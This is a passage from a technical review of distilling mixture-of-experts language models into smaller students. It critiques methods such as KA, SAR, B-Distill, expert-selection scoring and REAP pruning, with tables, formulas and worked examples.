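KA and SAR beat GKD by 0.6 to 1.9 points with every MoE teacher. Using all the experts gave a smaller gain with two teachers and lowered the score by 0.29 with the 2-of-16 teacher.

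Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. When Kim, Chu and Yang varied λ for the 4-of-16 teacher, KA scored 25.72 at λ = 0.01, 25.35 at 0.03 and 25.71 at 0.05. The dip has no obvious cause, so differences of about 0.4 points may mean little. Using all the experts improved this teacher's student by less than that, 0.25 points.

KA also has an advantage unrelated to experts. As Kim, Chu and Yang describe the algorithm, the student takes M gradient steps on each answer it writes, so with M = 2 it takes twice as many as it would under a method with a single teacher pass. They don't report results for GKD with the extra steps. Extra steps can't explain SAR's gains, because SAR doesn't need a second student step.

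The gains were also uneven. KA and SAR beat GKD by 0.9 to 3.4 points on Super-NaturalInstructions, a large and varied collection of tasks, but scored below it with all three teachers on the 80 Vicuna questions. A broad improvement in what the student learns from the teacher would probably have raised both scores, although 80 questions is a small sample.

ROUGE-L is in any case a poor measure of what a student inherits from its teacher. With the 4-of-16 teacher, the SAR student scored 25.91 and the teacher 24.75. A student can therefore score higher by writing answers closer to the reference answers, whether or not it has become more like its teacher. Neither the average nor the scores on individual datasets show whether the student learned anything the teacher does only occasionally.

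### Why the dense teacher taught better

The last row of the table may matter more than the gains from KA and SAR. The dense teacher, Sheared-Llama-2.7B, was about as good as the MoE teachers, but its students did better in five of the six comparisons under KD and GKD, all except GKD with the 4-of-16 teacher. Under KD, the students of all three MoE teachers scored below 21.82, the student's score without distillation. Kim, Chu and Yang conclude that existing methods are poorly suited to extracting knowledge from an MoE teacher.

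That would be a serious problem for anyone distilling an MoE, but the dense teacher and the student are both Sheared-Llama models, made by pruning a larger Llama model. This shared origin may make the dense teacher easier for the student to match, even if neither teacher has any hidden knowledge. Kim, Chu and Yang needed teachers of similar quality that shared the student's tokenizer, and they say they could find no other suitable set of models. A fairer test would be to train a dense and an MoE teacher from scratch on the same data and distil both into an unrelated student.

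### A test on Qwen3-30B-A3B

Kim, Yun and colleagues tried the simplest version of the idea on a much larger teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They set it to use between 8 and 128 experts in each layer while they distilled it into a dense student with 3.3 billion parameters, built partly from copies of the teacher's experts. Each run used 0.3 billion tokens of web text and the forward KL divergence. The table gives percentage accuracy, and the average covers five multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and MMLU is the 57-subject exam mentioned earlier.

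| Active experts per layer | Average | Change | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (normal) | 43.41 | – | 41.1 | 31.7 |
| 16 | 44.11 | +0.70 | 40.9 | 32.8 |
| 32 | 43.63 | +0.22 | 40.6 | 32.5 |
| 64 | 42.71 | −0.70 | 39.5 | 32.1 |
| 96 | 42.39 | −1.02 | 38.8 | 31.6 |
| 128 (all) | 41.78 | −1.63 | 38.3 | 31.6 |

Kim, Yun and colleagues suggest that the next-ranked experts add complementary knowledge and that the lowest-ranked ones add noise. The two separate tests partly fit this idea. HellaSwag scores fell at every step, while MMLU scores rose by about a point and then returned to their starting level. Perhaps the extra experts contributed some facts but also blurred the teacher's predictions about ordinary language.

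The gain from 16 experts is probably real but small. Elsewhere in the study, three runs that seem to have had identical set-ups scored between 43.25 and 43.41. A difference of 0.70 therefore looks larger than ordinary variation between runs, but 0.22 is harder to distinguish from it. Using 16 experts also roughly doubles the teacher's computation in each MoE layer. Kim, Yun and colleagues decided the gain was too modest to justify the extra computation and went back to 8 experts for their longer runs.

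The Llama-MoE students did well with nearly all of the teacher's experts active and the Qwen3 students did not, but the two studies agree better if we compare the number of active experts with the number each teacher normally uses. Using four times the normal number raised the average score by 0.25 and 0.50 points with the two larger Llama-MoE teachers, and by 0.22 with Qwen3. Using eight times the normal number lowered it by 0.29 with the 2-of-16 teacher and by 0.70 with Qwen3. These differences are small and come from different tests, so the match may be a coincidence.

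It would make sense, however, if the harm came from combining too many experts that had not trained together. *A Stronger Teacher Within*, drawing on earlier work, gives this as the reason that simply activating more experts can make an MoE model worse. During training, the experts in a layer adapt to the usual number of active experts. When many more contribute at once, the layer may produce outputs unlike any that the later layers have processed before.

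### B-Distill and its sampling algorithm

*Balanced Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models with Mix-of-Experts* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents B-Distill, the method most explicitly aimed at expert coverage. The paper uses "expert-coverage deficiency" to mean that ordinary distillation draws on only the few experts the teacher's router activates, so the knowledge in the others doesn't reach the student.

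Their student is also an MoE. B-Distill matches each student layer with a teacher layer, and each student expert with one or more teacher experts. In every matched layer, it starts from the teacher's gate probabilities p and repeats three steps K times:

1. Draw an expert e at random according to p.
2. Add the following term to the loss, where the two vectors h are the hidden states of the student's and the teacher's version of expert e:

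$$p_e\, \lVert h_e^{S} - h_e^{T} \rVert^2$$

3. Multiply p_e by 0.2, then rescale p so that it sums to one.

The last step makes the algorithm less likely to draw the same expert again. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with four experts and four draws:

| Draw | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 2 |
| Second | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 1 |
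| Third | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 3 |
| Fourth | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 4 |

Expert 4 begins with a quarter of expert 2's probability, but its loss term ends up with a similar weight (0.41 against 0.48). The order of draws in the example is lucky, because the algorithm can draw one expert twice and miss another. The main experiments used only three draws. With the example's starting probabilities, three draws would include expert 4 about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent if the algorithm didn't reduce the probabilities of experts it had already drawn.

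B-Distill also trains the student's router to match the teacher's gate probabilities, with a bonus for spreading tokens more evenly over the experts. Liu and colleagues tested the whole method on two pairs of models, using Dolly as the transfer set. The scores are again ROUGE-L averages over five instruction datasets.

| | Llama, 8B to 1B | Qwen3, 4B to 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 25.15 | 17.09 |
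| Student without distillation | 21.21 | 10.64 |
| KD | 21.71 | 11.21 |
| GKD | 22.01 | 14.39 |
| SAR | 21.76 | 13.25 |
| Best of the ten earlier methods | 22.32 | 14.68 |
| B-Distill | 23.76 | 16.37 |
| B-Distill without the sampling | 22.80 | 12.96 |
| B-Distill without the router training | 22.37 | 10.35 |

B-Distill scored highest on both pairs, and also on medical and legal exam questions. The sampling accounts for part of this, since removing it lowered the scores by 0.96 and 3.41 points. Removing the router training lowered them more. With the sampling but not the router training, the smaller Qwen3 student scored slightly below a student with no distillation.

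SAR scored below GKD on both pairs, the opposite of what Kim, Chu and Yang found. The models were different, so this doesn't refute their result, but it suggests that SAR's advantage depends on the set-up.

Student scores rose as K, the number of draws, went from one to three, then fell at four and five. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to noise and an uneven load on the experts. Whatever the cause, if the gains from sampling came from reaching more experts, we might have expected scores to keep rising, because further draws should have made coverage more complete.

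### Why B-Distill says little about rarely routed experts

Liu and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they made their MoE teachers by adding small MoE layers, with four experts each, to dense Llama and Qwen3 models. Most of each teacher's knowledge presumably came from the original dense model. They then fine-tuned each teacher on a dataset and distilled it on the same one, so the transfer set contained the examples the added experts had been fine-tuned on. The experiment was therefore unlikely to produce the coverage loss that would worry a developer, in which an expert learned something from text that the transfer set leaves out.

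Liu and colleagues' formula for an MoE layer also adds up the outputs of all four experts, with no top-k selection. If their models work that way, every expert contributes to every token, and what they call a deficiency of coverage means that some experts have low weights. The student would then get a weak signal from those experts, rather than no signal, as happens when the router never selects an expert.

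The sampling also wouldn't reach rare experts in a large model. Three draws can include at most three of the 128 experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. If an expert has a gate probability of one in a million on some token, each earlier draw can multiply the chance of drawing it by at most five, so the chance of including it in three draws is at most 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 in a million. The algorithm could start from equal probabilities instead, but it would then mostly draw experts with nothing relevant to contribute.

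### What an expert contributes when the teacher is forced to use it

In the earlier example with two experts, the transfer set contained only numbers up to 3, which expert A doubles. The student therefore answered 10 for an input of 5, whereas expert B's rule of 10 − x gives 5.

Now suppose the developer forces the teacher to use both experts, with a weight of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. On the transfer set, the teacher's output becomes

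$$0.9 \cdot 2x + 0.1\,(10 - x) = 1.7x + 1$$

The student learns this line and answers 9.5 for an input of 5, which is slightly better than 10. But it now answers 1 for an input of 0, where the correct answer is 0. If the two experts had equal weights, the student would answer 7.5 for an input of 5 and 5 for an input of 0. B does affect the student, but it also causes errors on inputs that the student would otherwise have got right.

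Even this small benefit depends on B following the same formula for inputs it never normally receives, which training does not ensure. If B happened to output 4x for numbers up to 3, the student would learn 2.2x and answer 11 for an input of 5, a worse answer than if the developer had left B switched off.

Training adjusts an expert only on the tokens that the router sends to it. Suppose a developer forces an expert that specialises in Icelandic verse to run on a mathematical proof. The expert receives a vector that represents part of the proof, so there is no verse to continue. It will barely change the teacher's predictions if its gate probability is tiny, and may change them in ways unrelated to verse if the probability is larger. Using all 128 experts in every layer therefore covers every expert, but it doesn't add inputs that produce the missing behaviour.

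Experts that only just miss selection are more promising. The router probably selects them for many similar tokens, so they have had relevant training. This would explain why the students of Qwen3-30B-A3B improved with the next eight experts and got worse with the lowest-ranked ones. But these experts are also the least likely to have learned something the transfer set doesn't cover, because similar text would often activate them anyway.

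The Llama-MoE teachers may have had no experts selected rarely enough to test the problem. In the 4-of-16 model, each expert would process 25 per cent of the tokens if routing were even. If the Dolly examples averaged 100 tokens, the transfer set would contain 1.4 million tokens, and even an expert selected a hundredth as often as average would process about 3,500 of them. Kim, Chu and Yang did not report selection frequencies, so we can't rule out that the router never used a few experts, but there is no sign that the gains came from them.

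### Other explanations for the gains

The extra experts may help by smoothing the teacher's predictions. Adding up the outputs of many experts is somewhat like averaging the predictions of several models, which tends to cancel out individual errors and make the result less extreme. A small student might find such targets easier to match. It might also overfit less, which is a real risk in training like Kim, Chu and Yang's, with ten passes through 14,000 examples. Smoothing could explain why they saw the students improve without the teacher improving, even if the extra experts held no distinctive knowledge.

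The Llama-MoE experts may also have been unusually easy to combine because of how the models were built. The title of the paper that introduced them indicates that their developers started from a dense Llama model and continued its pre-training. Developers usually do this by cutting each feed-forward network into pieces and turning each piece into an expert. If that happened here, all the pieces once worked together on every token, and switching them back on would partly restore the original network. The results would then be a poor guide to models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which most experts have never been active together. However, using four times the normal number of experts had a similar effect in both sets of results, which is slight evidence against this.

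Two comparisons could separate these explanations. The developer could use the normal number of experts but soften the teacher's probabilities until their average spread matched the widened teacher's. If the student gained just as much, smoothing would be enough to explain the improvement. The developer could also keep the wider selection but replace each extra expert's output with random noise of the same size. A similar gain would suggest that the extra experts acted as regularisation. None of the three studies includes either comparison.

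Neither run would show whether the method can pass on a rare behaviour. A researcher could test this with the planted rule about knitting patterns proposed earlier. The teacher would use 16 experts, or all 128, on a transfer set with no knitting patterns, and the researcher would then check whether the student adds "velt" and "sarn" to the correct rows. It probably wouldn't, because the expert learned to produce those words at the ends of numbered rows, and the transfer set has none. If the student did learn the rule, developers would have a way to transfer behaviours without first finding the text that triggers them.

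## Building a dense student from a subset of the teacher's experts

A developer can also copy some of the teacher's experts into the student before distillation, so that the student has them even if the router never selects them on the transfer set. The student still depends on the transfer set to learn what the other experts do, and these are usually the great majority. Kim, Yun and colleagues made their dense student from Qwen3-30B-A3B this way, and their best version kept only 8 of the 128 experts in each layer.

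### Joining experts into one dense layer

The conversion works as follows:

1. The developer runs the teacher on a calibration set and gives every expert a score.
2. In each layer, the developer keeps the K experts with the best scores. If K is larger than k, the number the teacher uses per token, the developer sorts them into k groups and averages the weights within each group.
3. The developer joins the resulting k experts side by side into a single feed-forward network.
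4. The developer copies the attention modules, embeddings and normalisation layers unchanged, then distils from the original teacher.

The joined layer computes

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, f_j(x)$$

This formula differs from that of an MoE layer in that each weight α_j is a constant, either 1/k or proportional to expert j's score. The student has no router, so the same eight experts process every token with the same weights. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B is 768 units wide, so the joined network is 6,144 units wide and the whole student is about a ninth of the teacher's size.

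A student like this barely works before distillation. The best version had a perplexity of 5,134 on Wikipedia text, compared with roughly 20 to 30 for the finished students.

### Scoring experts by frequency, confidence and diversity

The obvious score is selection frequency, q. Kim, Yun and colleagues also tried the average gate probability over all tokens and a version of the average weight defined earlier. All three rank frequently used experts higher, and in practice they gave nearly the same selection.

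*Conditional probability* measures how confident the router is when it does select an expert. It is the average gate probability p over only those tokens:

$$c_e = \frac{\sum_t \mathbf{1}[e \in S(x_t)]\, p_e(x_t)}{\sum_t \mathbf{1}[e \in S(x_t)]}$$

An expert that the router seldom selects can therefore still get a high score. The *activation-weighted* form also takes account of how large the expert's outputs are:

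$$a_e = c_e \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert f_e(x_t) \rVert^2}$$

The second factor averages over all T calibration tokens, including those the router sends to other experts. A specialist's score therefore depends partly on what it does with tokens it would not normally process.

These scores rate each expert separately, so a developer could end up keeping several near-duplicates. The diversity criterion rates sets of experts instead. It uses a matrix M that combines the scores with the similarity of the experts' outputs, and looks for the set S that maximises a log-determinant:

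$$M_{ij} = \sqrt{a_i a_j}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(x_t) \cdot f_j(x_t), \qquad \max_{S}\; \log\det(M_S + \lambda I)$$

Here M_S is the submatrix for the experts in the set, and λ is a small constant for numerical stability. The determinant is large if the experts have high scores and their outputs point in different directions. Checking every set would take too long, so the algorithm adds one expert at a time, each time choosing the one that increases the determinant most.

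For example, suppose a developer wants to keep two of these four experts:

| Expert | Selection frequency | Conditional probability | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| B | 30% | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| C | 2% | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| D | 1% | 0.45 | 0.0045 |

Ranking by frequency would keep A and B, and so would ranking by the product. Ranking by conditional probability would keep C and D.

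Suppose that all outputs have length 1 and that C and D have nearly the same outputs (cosine similarity 0.95), while all other pairs are unrelated. Leaving out λ, the determinant for two experts is c_i c_j(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their similarity. It is 0.022 for C and D but 0.10 for B and C, the highest of any pair. The diversity criterion would therefore keep B and C, one busy expert and one specialist.

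### Results after 0.3 billion tokens

Kim, Yun and colleagues combined seven scores, five ways of grouping experts, two ways of setting the fixed weights and five values of K, from 8 to 128. They measured the perplexity of all 350 combinations without distillation. For each of the 35 pairs of score and grouping, they then distilled the best combination on 0.3 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

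Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests was about 37 per cent with the frequency-based scores, 40 to 41 per cent with the two confidence scores and 42 to 43 per cent with the diversity criterion. Guessing would give 30 per cent, so the best student, at 43.41 per cent, was nearly twice as far above chance as the frequency-based students. The teacher scored 79.65 per cent. Changing how the experts were grouped changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

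Kim, Yun and colleagues conclude that experts the router selects rarely but confidently make a better starting point than frequently selected generalists. The evidence that the chosen experts are rare is indirect. The best set had an overlap of at most 0.08 with the sets chosen by frequency, but two random sets of 8 experts out of 128 would share about 0.06 of their members. The best method therefore seems to select experts independently of frequency rather than favour rare ones.

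That makes its success more surprising. In any layer, the student has, on average, as many of the teacher's selected experts as the sum of the kept experts' selection frequencies. If those frequencies are average, the sum is 8 × 6.25 per cent, or 0.5 of the teacher's eight selected experts. On most tokens, the student would therefore have none of the experts the teacher uses in a given layer, yet it learns more than a student made from the most frequently selected experts.

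Perhaps the student quickly relearns what the busy experts do because it is so common in the transfer set, but would take far longer to relearn what the specialists do. If so, copying weights is most useful for the knowledge that a transfer set conveys worst. Another possible explanation is that the busy experts resemble one another, so copying eight of them wastes space. Kim, Yun and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these explanations.

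Changing the training loss from forward KL to reverse KL lowered the best student's accuracy from 43.41 to 37.17 per cent. This fits the derivatives given earlier, since a badly damaged student assigns almost no probability to many of the right tokens.

### Results after 4 billion tokens

Four students then trained on about 4 billion tokens. The table gives percentage accuracy, with a small model from the Qwen Team for reference.

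| Student | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 8 confident, diverse experts | 58.10 | 46.1 |
| 16 frequently selected experts, merged into 8 | 53.46 | 32.7 |
| Dense Qwen3-32B, pruned | 51.84 | 26.6 |
| Teacher's attention, random feed-forward networks | 45.44 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (for reference) | 66.63 | 62.6 |

The largest gap is on MMLU, the exam that depends most on factual knowledge. Guessing scores 25 per cent on it, so the frequency-based student was only about 8 points above chance, while the best student was about 21 points above.

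The students in the first two rows have experts chosen by different scores, and only the frequency-based student's experts are merged. Shorter runs suggest that merging didn't cause its lower score. Kim, Yun and colleagues distilled students with eight unmerged experts each from the teacher's base version, before post-training, for 0.3 billion tokens. The frequency-based student scored 34.01 per cent and the diverse one 42.59. Merging 16 experts raised the frequency-based student's score to 37.17, so merging probably helped in the longer training run too.

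The same runs give some reason to doubt that the diversity criterion helps. With the base teacher, the activation-weighted score alone gave 42.81 per cent, slightly more than the 42.59 per cent with the diversity criterion. The evidence that confidence works better than frequency is stronger than the evidence that diversity adds a further gain.

The comparison with the dense teacher does not clearly contradict the earlier finding that a dense teacher taught better than an MoE, because the student made from Qwen3-32B had lost about nine-tenths of its parameters in a single step. Pruning and distilling in several stages raised the dense teacher's student from 33.28 to 40.20 per cent at 0.3 billion tokens, within about 3 points of the best MoE-based student. The staged version has no result at 4 billion tokens.

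Even the best student was too weak to reveal much about subtler behaviour. When Kim, Yun and colleagues had it write out its reasoning on 567 MMLU questions, 54.5 per cent of its answers were incoherent or stuck in a loop.

### Results with two other teachers

Kim, Yun and colleagues repeated the 0.3-billion-token test with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 routed and 2 shared experts per layer, and gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 routed experts. Each student kept as many routed experts as its teacher uses per token, without merging. It also kept any shared experts.

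| Score | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6 of 64) | gpt-oss-20b (4 of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency | 40.04 | 32.15 |
| Conditional probability | 38.07 | 32.86 |
| Activation-weighted | 40.37 | 33.36 |
| Activation-weighted, with diversity | 42.39 | 33.71 |
| Random feed-forward networks | 30.25 | 30.46 |

The combined method performed best with both teachers, but confidence alone did worse than frequency on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. That counts against the idea that specialists are always the best experts to copy. Specialists seemed likely to do especially well with this teacher because its shared experts should already supply the general skills.

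The gap between the best and worst scores was 7.1 points for Qwen3, 4.3 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.6 for gpt-oss-20b. This may be because a layer with fewer experts contains fewer duplicates to avoid. Kim, Yun and colleagues warn that gpt-oss-20b also differs in other ways. It is a reasoning model that they tested without its usual chat format, and all its students scored close to chance.

### Why separate scores can keep duplicates

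Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that choosing experts one by one can fail badly if some are duplicates. In the simplest case of their theorem, a layer has three experts and the developer keeps two. The inputs fall into three equally common types, and the router sends each type to a different expert. The first two experts are identical, so either could handle both of their input types, while the third handles only its own.

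The duplicates respond to two-thirds of inputs and the specialist to one-third, so the duplicates have larger average outputs and higher activation-weighted scores. A developer who ranks the experts separately therefore keeps both duplicates and gets a third of the inputs wrong. The diversity criterion keeps one duplicate and the specialist, which together reproduce the layer perfectly. With eight duplicates, seven specialists and room for eight experts, ranking them separately would lead to errors on 7 of 15 inputs.

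The theorem shows that this failure can happen, but doesn't establish that it is common in real models. It also shows a weakness in the activation-weighted score, which favours the duplicates only because it averages their outputs over every input. If it averaged over only the tokens the router sends to each expert, all the experts in this example would tie.

### What happens to the other 120 experts

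Keeping 8 experts in each of 48 layers discards 5,760 of the teacher's 6,144 experts, or about 27 billion parameters. The student has to relearn whatever those experts did from the teacher's outputs on FineWeb-Edu. The teacher keeps all its experts during distillation and routes tokens as usual, so a discarded expert can still influence the student, but only if the router selects it for a token in that web text.

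Copied experts can also lose their skills during distillation, because they process every token in the dense student and any training step can alter them. Suppose the student contains an expert for Icelandic verse, but the transfer set has no verse. The distillation loss then doesn't penalise changes that destroy the expert's skill, and the student may lose it while learning to predict web pages. A researcher could measure this by copying an expert with the planted knitting rule, distilling without any knitting patterns and testing for the rule at intervals.

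Kim, Yun and colleagues state the main risk, that "Fixed experts may lose domain-specific capabilities", so they tested the four longer-trained students on a wider range of tasks. The table gives some of the results. Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts a reference text, so lower is better.

| Test | Confident, diverse | Frequent, merged | Pruned dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (% correct) | 12.05 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
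| Finding information in long texts (% correct) | 89.94 | 80.86 | 80.09 |
| Reading comprehension in ten languages (% correct) | 35.01 | 26.19 | 25.99 |
| Text in ten languages (bits per byte) | 1.323 | 1.334 | 1.322 |
| Python solutions, HumanEval (bits per byte) | 0.703 | 0.837 | 0.695 |
| Records of tool use (bits per byte) | 0.780 | 0.859 | 0.817 |

The student with confident, diverse experts led on seven of the nine measures in the full set. But the choice of experts made hardly any difference to how well the three students predicted plain text in ten languages. FineWeb-Edu is an English collection and may have given all of them little chance to relearn the knowledge of other languages held in the discarded experts.

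These tests compare the students only with one another. Without the teacher's scores, we can't tell how much ability each student lost in a given field, or whether it lost more in fields that depend on rarely routed experts.

### How the calibration set affects which experts survive

The 512 Wikipedia sequences that Kim, Yun and colleagues used for calibration contain 85,352 tokens. An average expert would be selected for about 5,300 of them, but an expert with a selection frequency of one in 100,000 would have a roughly even chance of never being selected. Their definition gives an expert that the router never selects a conditional probability of zero, so the student almost certainly won't receive it, even if the router would assign it a high probability on text outside the calibration set.

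The choice of experts was fairly stable across samples of Wikipedia. Of the experts chosen using half as many tokens, 91.7 per cent were also chosen using the larger reference set. But agreement between samples of Wikipedia is weak evidence about other kinds of text.

Changing the subject of the calibration text had a larger effect. Calibrating on code changed about 30 per cent of the chosen experts, and calibrating on maths changed 25 per cent. Across calibration on Wikipedia, code, maths, instructions and a mixture of test questions, an average of 4.33 experts per layer were chosen every time, and 2.83 were chosen for only one of the five.

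Kim, Yun and colleagues distilled two of the alternative students. Average accuracy rose from 43.41 per cent for the student calibrated on Wikipedia to 44.42 with maths and 45.01 with the mixture of questions from the training portions of the evaluation tests. They regard these changes as small. However, all the results are averages over English multiple-choice tests, so they are weak evidence about specialised skills. A better check would be to calibrate one student on code and another on Wikipedia, then compare them on programming.

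Their theory explains why rare experts are so hard to score. Let n be the number of calibration tokens, N the number of experts in the layer and q_min the selection frequency of the rarest one. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error in every expert's estimated conditional probability is at most

$$\frac{4}{q_{\min}} \sqrt{\frac{2\log(8N^2/\delta)}{n}}$$

The rarest expert appears in the bound because its average is computed from the fewest tokens. If q_min falls by a factor of ten, n has to rise by a factor of 100 to keep the error the same.

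The full guarantee, which covers the choice of experts, also requires this error to be at most half of c_min, the lowest true conditional probability in the layer. Rearranging gives

$$n \ge \frac{128 \log(8N^2/\delta)}{q_{\min}^2\, c_{\min}^2}$$

For Qwen3-30B-A3B and 95 per cent confidence, n would have to be at least 484,000 even if every expert had the average frequency of 6.25 per cent and a conditional probability of 1, which is impossibly favourable. If the rarest expert had a frequency of one in a thousand, n would have to be at least 1.9 billion. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a calibration set of 85,352 tokens. The chosen experts may still be right, because such bounds are usually very pessimistic and the measured agreement between samples was high.

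### Distortion from fixed weights and merging

Fixing a specialist expert's weight makes it contribute too little on its own inputs and too much on all others. Suppose the teacher gives an expert a weight of 0.6 on Icelandic verse and never selects it for anything else. With uniform weights, the student gives that expert a weight of 0.125 on every token. The expert then contributes about a fifth of what it should on verse and adds irrelevant output everywhere else.

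Distillation has to correct this, and the student's initial perplexity depends heavily on the constant weights given to the experts. One set of eight experts, chosen by the activation-weighted score, gave a perplexity of 6,334 with uniform weights and 31,273 with weights proportional to the scores.

Merging experts causes a further distortion, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, analysed for methods that keep the router. Two experts i and j together contribute

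$$g_i f_i + g_j f_j = (g_i + g_j)\,\big[\,r f_i + (1 - r) f_j\,\big], \qquad r = \frac{g_i}{g_i + g_j}$$

The ratio r changes from token to token because the router adjusts it. In their simplified model, a merged expert has to use a fixed ratio α instead, which leaves an average squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i + g_j)^2\, (r - \alpha)^2\, \lVert f_i - f_j \rVert^2\big]$$

No choice of α can remove this error if the two experts differ and the router varies how it mixes them.

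The value of α is a serious problem for rare experts because the two existing merging methods that Lasby and colleagues tested average the experts' weights in proportion to how often they are used. If the router selects one expert for 10 per cent of tokens and another for 0.1 per cent, the rare expert makes up only about 1 per cent of the merged one, so the merge nominally keeps it but almost erases it.

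A merged student may start out better than an unmerged one but perform worse after distillation. In tests by Kim, Yun and colleagues using the activation-weighted score, merging 16 experts into 8 cut the starting perplexity from 6,334 to 2,002. After distillation, however, the merged student scored 40.50 per cent and the unmerged one 42.52 per cent.

### Compression methods that keep the router

Most methods for shrinking an MoE model produce a smaller MoE. The remaining experts keep their specialised roles because the router still assigns tokens to each one. The methods differ in how they handle rarely routed experts.

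REAP, the method that Lasby and colleagues propose, removes whole experts. Its score is the expert's average contribution on the tokens for which the router selects it:

$$s_e = \frac{1}{\lvert X_e \rvert} \sum_{x \in X_e} g_e(x)\, \lVert f_e(x) \rVert$$

where X_e is the set of those tokens. The score doesn't depend on how large this set is, and Lasby and colleagues chose it partly to protect specialists that are seldom active but contribute a lot when they are.

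After half of Qwen3-Coder-480B's experts were removed without retraining, average accuracy on two programming tests was 1.0 per cent with frequency-based pruning and 61.9 per cent with REAP, compared with 63.6 per cent for the full model. For Kimi-K2, a trillion-parameter model, the corresponding figures were 5.6, 62.4 and 63.1 per cent. REAP's scores on general multiple-choice questions fell more than its programming scores, from 75.0 to 69.2 per cent for Qwen3-Coder-480B and from 78.0 to 64.3 per cent for Kimi-K2. Pei and colleagues saw a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1.

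REAP still depends on calibration, because the average is undefined for an expert that the router never selects. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead of code, programming accuracy collapsed, falling to zero for several compressed models. *SlimWise* (2026) describes a calibration mixture for REAP with six parts of 4,096 sequences each, or about 50 million tokens. That is nearly 600 times as many tokens as Kim, Yun and colleagues used, so it should leave far fewer experts unselected.

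When an expert the router would have chosen has been removed, the pruned model uses the next-ranked expert that remains. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) reports that, most often, some of the originally selected experts remain and others need substitutes. In the worst case, none remain. This may be more likely for rare behaviours if their experts tend to be selected together and all have low scores on the calibration set. *SlimWise* limits the damage by processing the prompt with the full model and using the pruned one only to generate the answer, so a discarded expert can still affect the answer through what the full model has stored about the prompt.

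*SlimMoE* (Li, Liang et al., 2025) keeps all 16 experts in each layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, trims each to 15 or 7 per cent of its original width, then distils on 400 billion tokens. Rare experts therefore lose the same share of their width as busy ones. The method chooses which units to remove by estimating how much each weight affects the distillation loss on a calibration set. If the router never selected an expert on that set, the estimates for all of that expert's weights would be zero, and the choice of which units to remove from it would be arbitrary.

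Their training signal also omits every next token that the teacher ranks below its eight most probable at each position.

Which experts the developer keeps may matter less after enough further training. In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compressed one MoE model with several pruning and merging methods, then trained each compressed model on 400 billion tokens, about 100 times as many as in the longest runs by Kim, Yun and colleagues. The final MMLU scores were between 68.7 and 69.7 per cent, and no method was consistently best across tests. Training on this text could apparently replace most of what the different methods had removed, at least as measured by common benchmarks.

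Copied weights can still help after long training, however. In another comparison by Tang and colleagues, students trained on 120 billion tokens with the same teacher and loss. The student that started from the teacher's pruned weights averaged 73.45 per cent, and one that started from random weights averaged 61.66 per cent.

Tang and colleagues also propose a compromise between pruning and merging. Half of the final experts are unaltered copies of the most important ones, and the other half are merged from less important experts. The merging weights are proportional to importance, so if the developer measures importance by routing frequency, a rarely routed expert still contributes almost nothing when merged with a frequently routed one.

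### Teachers designed to be divided

Developers could also train the teacher so that a subset of its experts works well by itself. EMO, a pre-training method that Wang, Bhagia and Min published in 2026, restricts each training document to a limited pool of experts. Experts that process the same kind of document should then learn to work together.

Kim, Yun and colleagues applied their conversion to a public EMO model with 127 routed experts per layer, and to an ordinary MoE with the same architecture and training data. They kept seven routed experts and the shared expert from each. Before distillation, the EMO student had a perplexity of 156 and the ordinary one 13,549. After distillation on 0.3 billion tokens, the EMO student had an average accuracy of 39.28 per cent and the ordinary one 35.67 per cent.

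Such a design might make losses easier to predict, because a developer could check which kinds of document a group of experts handles before discarding it. It could also make the losses more complete. If all of the teacher's knowledge of Icelandic verse is in one group, a student built without that group would depend even more on the transfer set containing such verse. Kim, Yun and colleagues tested the EMO student on the same five English benchmarks and on Wikipedia text, so it is unknown whether this happens.

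## What students of mixture-of-experts teachers have kept and lost

In published experiments, dense students that start without copies of their MoE teacher's experts have often kept between a quarter and two-fifths of the teacher's advantage over an ordinary model of the same size. Their transfer sets mostly resembled the teacher's training text, so much of the loss probably came from the students' limited capacity. But nearly all the results are averages, which could hide the loss of a rare behaviour.

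### How much of the advantage a student keeps

A small dense model learns a good deal without any teacher, so researchers need to know how much the teacher adds. Xue, He and colleagues (2022), in *One Student Knows All Experts Know*, measure this as

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{dense}}}{s_{\text{MoE}} - s_{\text{dense}}}$$

where each s is a test score and the dense model has the student's architecture but no teacher. The share is 0 per cent if the teacher made no difference and 100 per cent if the student caught up with it.

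Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) had already made this calculation in *Switch Transformers* for a family of MoE models that select one expert per token. The student, T5-Base, was a dense model with 223 million parameters that used about as much computation per token as the teachers. The transfer set was presumably C4, the web text on which they had pre-trained both kinds of model.

A student trained to match the predictions of a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher kept 3 per cent of the teacher's advantage. Starting the student from the teacher's non-expert weights raised the share to 20 per cent. Training on both the teacher's predictions and the correct tokens, with three-quarters of the weight on the correct tokens, raised it to 29 per cent. Copying the non-expert weights without distilling didn't help.

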